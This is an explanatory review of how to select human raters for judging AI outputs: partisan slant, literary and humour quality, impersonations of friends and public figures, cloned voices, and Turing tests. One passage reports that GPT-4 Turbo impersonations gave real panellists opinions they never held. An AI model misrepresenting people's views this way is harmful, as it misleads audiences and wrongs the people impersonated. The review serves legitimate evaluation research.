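Comparing two answers can show which leans further left, but not whether either is neutral, since both could lean the same way. Hall's essay describes asking raters whether they found an answer slanted and, if so, in which direction. A designer who wants to know whether a model's political jokes are balanced needs to ask a question like this as well as the pairwise one.

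Raters, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant when the models were asked to be neutral. This suggests that the raters were responding to the answers and not just to a general suspicion of AI.

### What perceived slant does not establish

An Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that the penalty deters crime, and raters saw it as left-leaning. A Democrat could recognise the answer as her party's position and still think it was right. Democrats and Republicans may therefore agree that an answer is slanted because they know which positions belong to which party, even if they disagree about whether it is unfair.

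Perceived slant does not show that an answer is inaccurate. Hall told Harrison that users may think a factually wrong answer is neutral and a correct one is not. The study mostly avoided this problem by asking questions whose answers depend on values. If supporters of one party rejected a well-established fact, they might call a plain statement of it biased, and reweighting the panel would only change how many people did so. Hall also warns that neutral answers can favour the status quo.

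Raters in the later study did seem to value neutrality. Democrats, Republicans and Independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers judged unslanted than to slanted ones. When an answer was slanted, supporters of the party it favoured rated it higher than other people did. Some of this could be a halo effect, since people who like an answer may be less inclined to call it slanted. (Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which makes AI models, on matters unrelated to the research.)

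### Experts with a rulebook

A designer can ask experts to apply written rules instead of balancing raters by party. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, took this approach for Forum AI, an evaluation company with which Hall is affiliated. They asked senior experts how they judged AI answers to political questions, then turned the experts' reasoning into a flowchart for deciding whether an answer is approximately neutral.

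The flowchart starts with the user's request. If the user asks for an argument for one side, the model may supply one, and a refusal counts as a failure of neutrality. If the request contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. A question about what the government should do calls for a balanced answer. So a speech for abolishing the death penalty would pass if the user had asked for it, although a member of the public who saw only the speech would probably call it left-leaning.

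Two experts independently applied the rules to about 160 answers and reached an alpha of 0.72 on whether each was neutral. They also judged whether about 100 answers that had failed leaned left, right or neither way, and reached an alpha of 0.65, just below the target of 0.67. The difference between the two alphas could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that direction is harder to judge than neutrality. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.60 to 0.83 for neutrality and from 0.51 to 0.78 for direction.

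An alpha of 0.72 shows that two people can apply this rulebook fairly consistently, but not that the rulebook is right or that a Democrat and a Republican would accept the resulting ratings. Goldfarb and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the lines, and leave open whether an equally qualified panel would have drawn them differently. They try to limit this risk by choosing experts with a range of views and using a bipartisan advisory board.

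A company can have the experts apply the rulebook to check whether its political writing meets a stated editorial standard, but it has to survey Republicans to find out whether Republican customers will feel that the product is against them.

### When a rater's politics changes the answer

Raters' politics doesn't affect every judgement about a political text. Van der Velden and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and about 2,000 in the United States. Some raters read clear statements, such as that Democrats want a tax on carbon emissions, and others read vague ones, such as that Democrats want carbon policy to be "implemented differently". The raters had to say whether the party supported the policy, opposed it or had taken no position.

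On the clear statements, a rater's ideological distance from the party made practically no difference to whether the rater answered correctly. On the vague ones, the difference between raters close to the party and those far from it was small, about ten percentage points in the Netherlands and five in the US. The direction of this effect was inconsistent and depended on what counted as a correct answer.

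For half the raters, the researchers replaced the party's name with an X. This did not reduce the effect of ideology, but in an exploratory analysis it made people about 15 percentage points more likely to read the vague statements correctly. Hiding names is rarely an option with political jokes, since a joke about Donald Trump seldom works without his name.

Liberals and conservatives can disagree more about what to do with a text than about what it means. In the study by Atreja and colleagues, liberals wanted social media companies to take more action against articles from conservative sources, and conservatives wanted more against articles from liberal ones. Comparing only the totals would have missed this difference, because both groups wanted action against about the same number of articles. For articles from sources without a known leaning, the correlations between the two groups' preferences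 were 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the action. They were 0.64 to 0.79 for conservative sources, and only 0.55 for removing articles from liberal sources.

Raters sometimes divide along lines other than party. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, trained a model on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults to predict which groups would view an image more favourably. The identity that divided raters varied by image, and some of the divisions she studied combined identities, such as Democratic women and Republican men. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) also found that gender and political identity were associated with how people labelled American images and Dutch texts. It recommends collecting such details about raters for any task.

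This is a reason to doubt that political and other adjustments can simply be added together. But a designer can't fill every combination. Three political groups, two genders and three age bands make 18 combinations, and 20 raters in each would mean 360 people. A reasonable compromise is to set quotas for the one or two divisions most relevant to the material and record the others, so that the designer can check for unexpected differences.

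### Asking raters to predict the other side

If Republicans are hard to recruit, a designer might ask Democrats how Republicans would react. Researchers call this vicarious rating. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, tested it on 2,338 YouTube comments about videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Raters said whether a comment offended them and whether it would offend people with other political leanings.

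To check the predictions, Pandita and colleagues took each group's most common answer for every comment and calculated an alpha between the predictions and the target group's own answers.

| Raters making the prediction | Whose reaction they predicted | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.247 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.354 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.330 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.353 |
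| Democrats | Independents | 0.268 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.323 |

Independents were the best predictors of both parties, but none of these figures is high. When all the non-Republicans said what offended them personally, their most popular answers had an alpha of 0.394 with those of Republicans, higher than either set of predictions about Republicans. The same comparison gave an alpha of 0.488 for Independents, again higher than both sets of predictions, and 0.321 for Democrats, slightly lower than both. The comparison is not quite fair, because pooling two groups gives a steadier majority than using one, but it gives little reason to think that asking people to imagine their opponents' reactions is worth the effort.

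Guessing who will object from a comment's target isn't reliable either. One comment attacking "Fricking Dems" over abortion and Covid deaths offended 66% of the Democrats who rated it, 78% of the Republicans and all of the Independents. Very few people rated any one comment, so the exact percentages mean little, but they are a reason not to assume that only the people under attack will object.

Low agreement within a party can also come from a few careless raters. In a second dataset of 5,000 social media comments, alpha was 0.185 among Republicans and 0.283 among Democrats. Pandita and colleagues then removed 17 raters whose answers fitted badly with everyone else's, 12 of them Republicans. The Republican alpha rose to 0.307, slightly above the Democratic alpha of 0.293. This filter is risky because removing people for disagreeing is bound to raise agreement. A Republican with sincere but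 unusual views could be removed along with someone clicking at random. Repeating some questions is a better way to tell the two apart.

Pandita and colleagues advise against replacing partisans with independents where a comment may contain coded insults that only the targeted group would notice, even if the budget is small and independents are good predictors. They also say that nobody yet knows how many raters from each group are needed for every item.

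### From slant and offence to jokes

None of the studies in this section asked Democrats and Republicans which political jokes they found funny, so applying them to humour takes some guesswork. The findings on slant probably transfer least, because judging which way a joke leans is different from reacting to it. A Republican can recognise that a joke is against his party and still laugh at it.

Offence is closer to amusement, but the link is weak. Meaney and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between funniness and personal offence, so personal offence accounted for less than 4% of the variation in funniness (0.19² ≈ 0.036). If that held for political jokes, even a large partisan gap in offence would imply only a small gap in amusement. The link might well be stronger when a joke is about the rater's own party, since the correlation comes from thousands of texts on all sorts of subjects.

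Partisan gaps depend on whose side the material comes from or attacks, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of jokes about each party. Democrats find 60% of the jokes about Republicans funny and 40% of the jokes about Democrats, and Republicans do the reverse. Both groups find half the jokes funny overall, so the totals show no partisan difference, despite a gap of 20 percentage points on each kind of joke. The designer should therefore report results separately for each combination of the rater's party and the joke's target.

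Matched jokes would make the test cleaner. The joke about Trump and Obama's lightbulb has an obvious counterpart in which Joe Biden replaces one of Trump's. If half the raters from each party saw each version, the designer could see whether changing the target changed who laughed. The match would be imperfect, because Biden may be less well known for undoing his predecessor's work. The designer should first ask a few people from each party whether both versions make sense.

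The panel also has to recognise the text as a joke. Atreja and colleagues used an item from The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, in which Bill Clinton declared that allegations of sexual misconduct should disqualify a man from public office. Raters gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for being misleading, and 78% wanted platforms to add a warning label. Some of them may also have found it funny, but they were asked about misinformation and not about humour. Even a politically balanced panel answering the same questions would not have shown the designer whether the joke worked.

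## Choosing raters by profession

Comedians, editors and novelists have spent years judging the kind of text that a panel will judge, and they usually charge more than members of the public. Studies often give the two groups different texts, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra money buys better verdicts or only different ones. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave both groups the same texts in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

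### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

The researchers picked 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and collected imitations of their writing of up to 450 words each. The human imitations came from 28 writers in leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each one, the researchers paid the writer $75 and provided 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. They gave the same instructions to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

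For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works except the passage it would have to imitate.

The 28 writers then served as trained readers, but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each comparison paired a human excerpt with an AI one that had the same content, both unlabelled, and readers had to pick one. In one task, they chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three trained readers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair on each question. Trained readers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgements.

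| Question and type of AI text | Trained: odds ratio | Trained: chose AI | Trained: kappa | General: odds ratio | General: chose AI | General: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

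On the quality of prompted text, the two groups reached opposite verdicts. After fine-tuning, both preferred the AI, general readers by a wider margin.

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because of how Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated them. They divided the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If a share p of choices goes to the AI, that is

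[p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]².

With p = 0.578, the odds p / (1 − p) are 1.37, and their square is 1.88, which matches the reported 1.87 apart from rounding. The odds ratio of 8.16 for style is likewise the square of the odds, so trained readers chose the AI excerpt nearly three times as often as the human one, not eight times.

The average for prompted text also doesn't show how much the models differed. Trained readers chose Claude's excerpts for quality 43% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split, but chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so its rise from 19% to 58% is the fairest measure of fine-tuning's effect. That comparison is still a little uneven. The first figure covers 50 authors and the second 30, and the researchers regenerated some fine-tuned excerpts that copied the original or left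 out part of the outline. They also had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing.

The trained readers' preference for the quality of fine-tuned text is the least certain of these results, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 3.02. The interval is probably too narrow, because it accounts for each reader judging several pairs but not for each of the 30 AI excerpts appearing in three pairs.

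GPT-4o was compared with talented younger writers imitating Margaret Atwood, so these results don't show that it writes better than Atwood herself. The writers were also the trained readers' peers, and a reader might have favoured work that sounded like her classmates'. But that can't explain the whole pattern, because the same readers preferred the AI's writing once it had been fine-tuned.

### What the agreement figures show

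Trained readers agreed with each other much more than general readers did. On the quality of fine-tuned text, their kappa was 0.67, which corresponds to two trained readers picking the same excerpt about 84% of the time. They preferred the AI 58% of the time, and they mostly agreed on which AI excerpts were better than the human ones and which were worse.

A kappa of 0.08 might suggest that the general readers were choosing at random, but random choices would have split evenly, and theirs favoured the AI. Weak agreement between individuals can still produce a fairly stable group verdict if the group is large. If r is the correlation between two raters' judgements, the reliability of the average of k raters is

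kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Kappa is a reasonable stand-in for r when raters choose between two options. Using it for judgments of the quality of prompted text gives a reliability of 0.68 for three trained readers and 0.62 for 19 general readers. The two panels' judgments are about equally repeatable, but the panels disagree with each other.

### Clichés and other marks of AI text

Chakrabarty and colleagues think that trained readers reacted to the habits of AI prose, such as clichés. In one of their examples, GPT-4o was prompted to imitate the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. It wrote a scene in which a man comes out to everyone he knows by email, and the weeks afterwards stretch out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle". All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them objected to this simile. When the fine-tuned model wrote the same scene, all three preferred the AI version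 and praised its narrative voice.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers used Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-generated. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. When trained readers judged prompted text, their odds of choosing an excerpt for quality were about 7.5 times lower at the highest Pangram score than at the lowest. General readers showed no such aversion to high-scoring excerpts.

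This adds less than it seems to, because Pangram scored nearly all the human excerpts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI excerpts close to 1. Its score therefore gave almost the same information as knowing who had written the text. The factor of 7.5 is just the reciprocal of the odds ratio of 0.13.

The cliché measurements are more informative. A language model listed possible clichés in each excerpt, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted. The proportion of words in clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices. Adding two other measures of style raised this to 25.4%. After fine-tuning, the contribution of clichés was close to zero. Clichés therefore seem to be part of what put trained readers off, but the three measures together leave about three quarters of the link unexplained.

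*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) studied the reasons that the same 28 writers and a smaller group of 131 general readers gave for their choices. The general readers talked mostly about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one excerpt was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

The question itself may have widened the gap. All raters were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality, and fluent prose is what a chatbot produces most readily. A general reader who followed the instructions literally had good reason to choose the AI. She might still have preferred to keep reading the human excerpt, but raters weren't asked which one they would rather continue.

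### Surface-focused and holistic readers

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for similar differences in five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary and variation in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded which features the predictions depended on.

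The readers fell into two types that largely matched their expertise, even though the sorting procedure had no information about anyone's profession. For surface-focused readers, who were mostly laypeople, the useful features were readability, vocabulary, and sentence length and complexity. For holistic readers, who were mostly experts, they were the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion.

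Each group of readers judged different stories. Business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with those of a small language model, and preferred the AI's 57.6% of the time. Literary critics preferred GPT-4 to the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron 13.1% of the time. Another group of experts preferred stories by early chatbots to stories from The New Yorker 2.2% of the time. The more expert readers also judged work by more expert human writers, so these figures can't show whether the readers' expertise or the writers' mattered more.

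Similarly, part of the difference between the two types of reader may come from the collections they read. If all the stories in a collection have sentences of about the same length, sentence length can't help predict readers' choices, however much they care about it. But literature students who had all read the same collection were divided between the two types, which counts against this explanation. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, and that "expert" may cover people with quite different training and taste.

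A designer could choose raters by these types without relying on job titles. Some people who have never studied writing read the way critics do, and a short trial with a few pairs of texts might identify them. But none of these studies tried recruiting a panel this way.

### A cartoon editor and the crowd

The widest reported gap between a professional and the public in judging humour comes from a study of The New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest. Readers send in about 6,000 captions a week, the magazine's staff remove the unfunny and offensive ones, and online voters rate the rest. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) used these votes to train and test models that write captions. They also asked a former cartoon editor of the magazine and six crowd workers to compare ten captions by Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, with the ten that voters had ranked highest. The workers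 preferred Claude's set 34% of the time, while the editor preferred it 1.6% of the time.

Both figures compare Claude with the best of thousands of attempts, so they are weak evidence of how it would do against an ordinary contestant. The editor's figure also doesn't show how much better he found the human captions, because he was choosing between sets of ten. If he thought most of the human captions were slightly better, he would choose the human set almost every time, even if he enjoyed several of Claude's jokes.

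In slides about the study, Zhang and colleagues compare two captions for a cartoon about aliens. A top human caption was "Oh sure, now you look at a map", while GPT-4o offered "We travel light-years, and we still need directions". The human line could also come from a quarrel in a family car. The editor explained his choices by saying that the human captions were "better phrased and more concise even independent from being funny", so by his own account he was partly judging craft.

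The editor seemed less out of touch with voters in a second test. He and the crowd workers compared the ten captions that voters had ranked highest with ten ranked around 1,000th. The editor picked the higher-ranked set 94% of the time, and the workers picked it about 57% of the time. He predicted a large crowd's taste far better than a few members of the public did by stating their own preferences.

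This may not hold for every editor, since the result comes from one person, probably Robert Mankoff, a co-author of the study who used to hold that post. People who vote in the contest presumably like the magazine's humour, which he had helped to shape, and he may have seen some of the captions before. The six workers had no particular connection with the magazine.

### Seven television joke writers

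Toplyn and Amir's *JEST* used only professionals as raters. *JEST* is a set of 80 short AI-generated texts for testing programs that rate jokes. Each text has an ordinary opening sentence and a second sentence that may or may not be funny. Seven writers with more than 120 years of combined television experience rated the texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny), without knowing where the texts came from. Each writer received $50.

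The writers were asked to judge how funny each text would be to typical American adults, not how funny they found it themselves. Toplyn and Amir argue that these writers are qualified to judge this because they have heard hundreds of studio audiences react to their jokes. That is plausible, but the benchmark contains no audience ratings to check it against. Yeomans and colleagues found that even friends and family are poor at predicting which jokes a person will like. Predicting the average of a large audience may be easier, and the cartoon editor's 94% is some evidence that some professionals can do it.

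The seven writers differed greatly in strictness, with average scores from 0.35 to 1.74. For the final benchmark, Toplyn and Amir kept only the three whose ratings were spread most evenly over the four scores. These three were also more generous than the rest.

| Measure | All seven raters | Three selected raters |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Texts on which all raters gave the same score | 20% | 41% |
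| Reliability of the panel's average | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Texts labelled "very funny" by majority vote | 18% | 35% |
| Texts labelled "not funny" by majority vote | 41% | 25% |

Keeping only three of the seven raters raised alpha from well below the customary cut-off of 0.667 to just above it. The higher figure measures agreement among these three people, and an eighth television writer would probably agree with them less. Much of the original disagreement came from differences in strictness, and keeping three raters with similar habits removed it. Identical scores became more common partly because three people can match more easily than seven.

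The method is also somewhat circular. Toplyn and Amir chose the 80 texts expecting about a quarter to receive each score. They then selected raters who spread their scores evenly, and so kept the people who best matched that expectation. The four stricter writers may have been right that most of the texts weren't funny.

Dropping four raters raised reliability only slightly. The formula above gives the average of seven raters with r = 0.40 a reliability of 0.82, which matches the reported figure, and the average of three raters with r = 0.68 about 0.87. The remaining raters agreed more, but having four fewer ratings to average offset most of that gain.

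How much the selection of raters matters depends on how the ratings are used. The two panels' average scores ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 (helped by the three raters who belonged to both panels), so someone comparing two jokes could use either panel. But the generous panel called almost twice the share of texts "very funny", so a developer measuring how often a program is very funny would get a different answer from each. Toplyn and Amir defend the generous panel partly by arguing that a chatbot should be an appreciative listener. That is a sensible choice for a product, but it doesn't show how funny Americans would find the jokes.

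### Better judgement or a different taste

One view is that experts notice quality that other readers miss. A person who has read a thousand short stories recognises a worn-out image, while someone new to it may think it is vivid. The trained readers agreed with one another, pointed to the same phrases and changed their verdict when the writing changed. Readers who merely disliked machines could not have changed their verdict in this way without labels showing which texts were machine-written. The cartoon editor could also tell good captions from mediocre ones, which the crowd workers could barely do.

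The opposing view is that experts share a professional taste that audiences don't. The trained readers came from similar programmes, were mostly aged 25 to 35, and had learned to prize a distinctive voice and distrust overwriting. People trained alike will agree whether or not their training was right. General readers given the same excerpts preferred the smoother ones. If a book is meant to please general readers, it is odd to call them mistaken about what they like.

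Both views can be partly true. Training can improve a person's judgement of craft, but it doesn't give an expert authority over what someone else would rather keep reading.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. General readers could judge a set of excerpts, read AI prose every day for a month, and then judge a new set. If they came to dislike the clichés, the trained readers' verdict would have predicted what ordinary customers would feel later. If their choices stayed the same, the trained readers' dislike would look more like a separate taste.

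Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the trained readers after revealing which excerpts were written by AI. Many had preferred some of the AI excerpts, and they began to doubt their own expertise or to say that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Professionals have more at stake than other raters in how AI writing compares with human writing, which is a further reason to hide the source from them until they have finished rating.

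### Matching the rater to the purpose

A publisher predicting sales needs ratings from general readers, while a literary magazine applying its own standard needs them from editors and writers. In 2024, a panel of creative-writing graduates would have told the publisher that prompted text was hopeless, even though most general readers preferred it. Those readers all had degrees, however, so a publisher with more varied customers would need a broader sample.

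Professionals are also useful to a developer looking for faults to fix. An engineer can do more with a complaint about a particular metaphor than with a comment like "easier to follow". If the professionals are meant to apply a standard, it helps to write it down, as the experts who rated political neutrality did.

Professionals can also stand in for an audience that is too expensive to assemble, as in *JEST*. The designer should check their predictions against the reactions of at least a small sample of that audience. If the designer has to drop some raters, it makes more sense to keep those who predict those reactions accurately than those whose scores are evenly spread.

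None of these studies compared one profession with another, so the choice between a writer, a comedian and an editor has to be based on what each does at work. Stand-up comedians and television writers find out quickly whether a line gets a laugh. Editors choose material for a readership, and novelists know most about technique. One person is too few, whatever the profession, because raters in the same profession can differ widely. The strictest of the seven television writers gave an average score one-fifth of the most generous writer's, and a designer who had hired only one of the seven would not have known whether that writer was strict or generous.

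If the budget allows for both professionals and the public, their results should stay separate. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained readers judging the quality of prompted text chose the human excerpt almost three times as often as the AI's. Pooling all raters' judgements of this text would give the AI 53% of the votes, which looks like a near tie.

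## Relatives, friends and adversaries as raters

A novelist can judge whether an imitation of a woman's emails is well written, but her brother can better judge whether it sounds like her, because he knows how she spells, what she jokes about and where she went last summer. However, he may judge less fairly than a stranger. He might refuse, out of loyalty, to believe a machine could sound like her, or he might reject a genuine email because she wrote it in a mood he had never seen. What he knows also depends on their relationship, since people write differently to a brother than to a manager.

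### How well friends recognise a friend

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat by text with somebody they knew or with an AI imitating that person. Twelve people were imitated in total. Each chat lasted three minutes and started from a set topic, which was either general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, or personal, such as a favourite holiday. The rater then scored the other party from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and gave a reason. The researchers revealed the answer before the next chat.

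The best imitation passed as the real person in 44% of its 108 conversations. Raters accepted the real person, whom they knew, in only 71% of 285. If half the conversations had been with the real person and half with this imitation, raters would have judged correctly about 63% of the time. AI systems took part in more than 70% of all the conversations, which could have taught raters to be suspicious, but this probably explains little of their error because their accuracy didn't change significantly from one round to the next.

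Shi and colleagues asked raters how close they were to the person, from 1 (strangers) to 7 (close family), and how often the two of them texted. Texting frequency and experience with AI were the only rater characteristics that significantly predicted accuracy. Closeness did not, and even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the person. A brother who regularly phones his sister may know her well but have little idea how she punctuates her texts. Yet interviews in *Social Media Clones* (2025) suggest that people expect close friends to notice a clone's mistakes more readily than acquaintances or strangers would.

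The best imitation wasn't easier to spot on personal topics either, perhaps because it could look up memories drawn from the person's old messages. It averaged 3.2 out of 7 on general topics and 4.2 on personal ones. The real people averaged 4.4 and 5.1, so the gap was no wider on personal topics. One rater gave a 6 to a simpler imitation that claimed to have given up photography, even though the rater didn't remember the friend having that hobby. Friends don't know everything about each other, so they may accept an invented detail as something they hadn't heard about.

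Most of the raters were computer science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI. Shi and colleagues think such people may be harder to fool than the general public, which fits their finding about AI experience. But few raters of that age can have been parents of the person imitated, so the sample is a poor guide to older relatives. A mother who seldom uses chatbots may know her son's habits better than his classmates do. If most raters were friends of about the same age, closeness may also have varied too little to show an effect.

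Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, also failed to show that closeness helps. They had groups of three friends play a game by text, in which one player answered naturally, another pretended to be that player, and the third guessed which was which. The guessers were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which could easily be chance. The three closest groups had the most extreme results. One got all three rounds wrong, and the other two got all three right. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that closeness can help the impersonator as well as the guesser. But with three rounds per group, coin tosses would also produce two or three such results among ten groups.

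In a second study, 20 friends of the paper's lead author each chatted with him and with an AI imitating him, without knowing that an AI was involved. Thirteen correctly chose the author, which is also compatible with chance (95% confidence interval: 43% to 82%).

The friends' comments were more informative than their votes. One complained that the AI overused emojis, and another that it wrote "let's gooooo" too early, when the author usually saves it for the end of a conversation. A third had called it incompetent and was suspicious when it didn't push back. A stranger could hardly have made these complaints. But of the seven friends who chose the AI over the author, five said they relied on writing style, so knowing how somebody writes can also make a friend easier to fool.

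### What strangers prefer

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test* that strangers can rank an AI imitation's answers above the real person's. They built five AI imitations of a volunteer from about ten years of the volunteer's private messages. The volunteer and the imitations then answered the same 60 questions. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile.

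The friends ranked the real answer first more often than they did any imitation. The strangers preferred an imitation that drew on memories of the old messages but had no training in the volunteer's style. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer chose big ones because you meet all kinds of people there. This imitation's answer also favoured big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger could find either answer plausible and has no way of knowing which is more typical of the volunteer.

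Both groups judged the same answers, so a difference in the material can't explain the result. But only 12 people took part, and they judged imitations of one person. The statistical tests count hundreds of comparisons, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues also excluded close relatives, so the study doesn't show whether relatives would have done better than friends.

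In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) had a much larger group judge imitations of public figures. They took 520 answers that 112 panellists had given on *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. For each answer, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia page, and asked it to answer as that person. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that AI had written some of them.

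Raters who saw one answer at a time found the AI's answers more authentic than the panellists' real ones. The effect size was 0.55, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every difference goes the same way. It was 0.28 when raters saw the two answers side by side and 0.25 when they saw one answer with the panellist's biography.

The raters did have some sense of who might say what. Real answers got lower authenticity ratings when the researchers attached a randomly chosen person's name to them. But the raters were about as confident in these ratings as in the others, so their confidence did not show that they knew the speaker well.

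404 Media quotes Herbold as calling the high authenticity ratings "really surprising", since authenticity is supposedly hard to fake. They are less surprising if raters had only a vague idea of how each panellist talks. Raters also judged the AI's answers much more coherent and relevant than the real ones, with effect sizes above 0.8 when they saw the answers one at a time. The panellists spoke live on television, while the AI produced tidy prose that often reused the words of the question. Raters may have mistaken clarity for authenticity, which would be another halo effect.

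Some of the AI's answers also gave panellists opinions they hadn't expressed. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers that raters had judged different in content, and in 13 of them the AI took a different position from the real panellist. They estimate that this happened in about 13% of all the AI's answers. A former adviser might have noticed the changed positions. Raters who were at least somewhat familiar with a panellist gave much the same ratings as everyone else, but there were too few of these ratings for a reliable test, and seeing a politician on television is very different from working for her.

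### Cloned voices

Friends and strangers also disagree about voices. For *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded pairs of people who knew each other and cloned their voices with AI. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Forty-seven strangers rated the same voices.

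People who knew the voices rated the clones about the same as or lower than the recordings for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Rosi and colleagues suggest that voice-cloning software may move accents and speaking styles closer to a norm that listeners prefer. Friends may notice that part of the accent is missing from a voice that strangers simply find pleasant. Affection for the speaker could also raise friends' ratings of the recordings. But listeners who knew the voices rated clones higher when they thought the clones sounded more like the speaker, so they were probably responding to accuracy as well.

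This experiment also bears on whether the person imitated should be on the panel. That person knows which facts are wrong, but may dislike a good copy for the same reason many people dislike hearing themselves on a recording. Listeners in the experiment who knew the voices tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own. A designer who has people rate their own clones should therefore also have them rate real recordings of themselves, and compare the two sets of ratings.

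Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that listeners found voice clones as realistic as human recordings. A clone could sound human to those listeners and still not sound like the speaker to a relative who knows the voice well.

### Interrogators and transcript readers

An "adversary" on a panel can be an interrogator who tries to expose a machine, a member of the group that a joke targets, or a rater told to find every fault in an output. Most of the evidence about interrogators comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The interrogator exchanges text messages with one hidden partner or two at once, and has to tell person from machine.

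Raters seem to tell people from AI more accurately when they ask the questions themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the original interrogators had been right in 64.8% of the same conversations. The students judged the most convincing version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real people. The interrogators had been evenly split on that version of GPT-4 because Rathi and colleagues selected the transcripts that way.

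An interrogator can follow up an evasive answer and see how long a reply takes, but a reader can't. However, the interrogators came from social media and the readers were psychology students, so the comparison may also reflect differences between the two groups. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the readers' errors, because they recognised ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 85% of the time and became more accurate as they worked through their 50 transcripts.

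Live interrogators also often mistake newer models for people. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators chose it as the human 73% of the time. In a later 15-minute version of the experiment, they chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots consistently predicted which interrogators would do well, whereas raters' AI experience did in *IMPersona*.

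Students at the University of California San Diego were slightly better than online workers at identifying the human. They chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69% of the time, while online workers chose it over one another 76% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students may have done better because they could ask about campus details. If so, even a little shared background helps. But the students did better with nearly every kind of question, including logic and mathematics, so local knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They may also have been better at convincing fellow students that they were human.

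Questions about the weather were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's experiments, but Shi and colleagues found that questions about current events, the other person's location or conditions there were good at exposing an imitation. The results may differ because a friend, unlike a stranger, often knows where the other person is and can check the answer. Jones and Bergen had also given their models recent news. A model that can search the web can look up last night's football score, so questions about public events are no longer a dependable test, even for friends.

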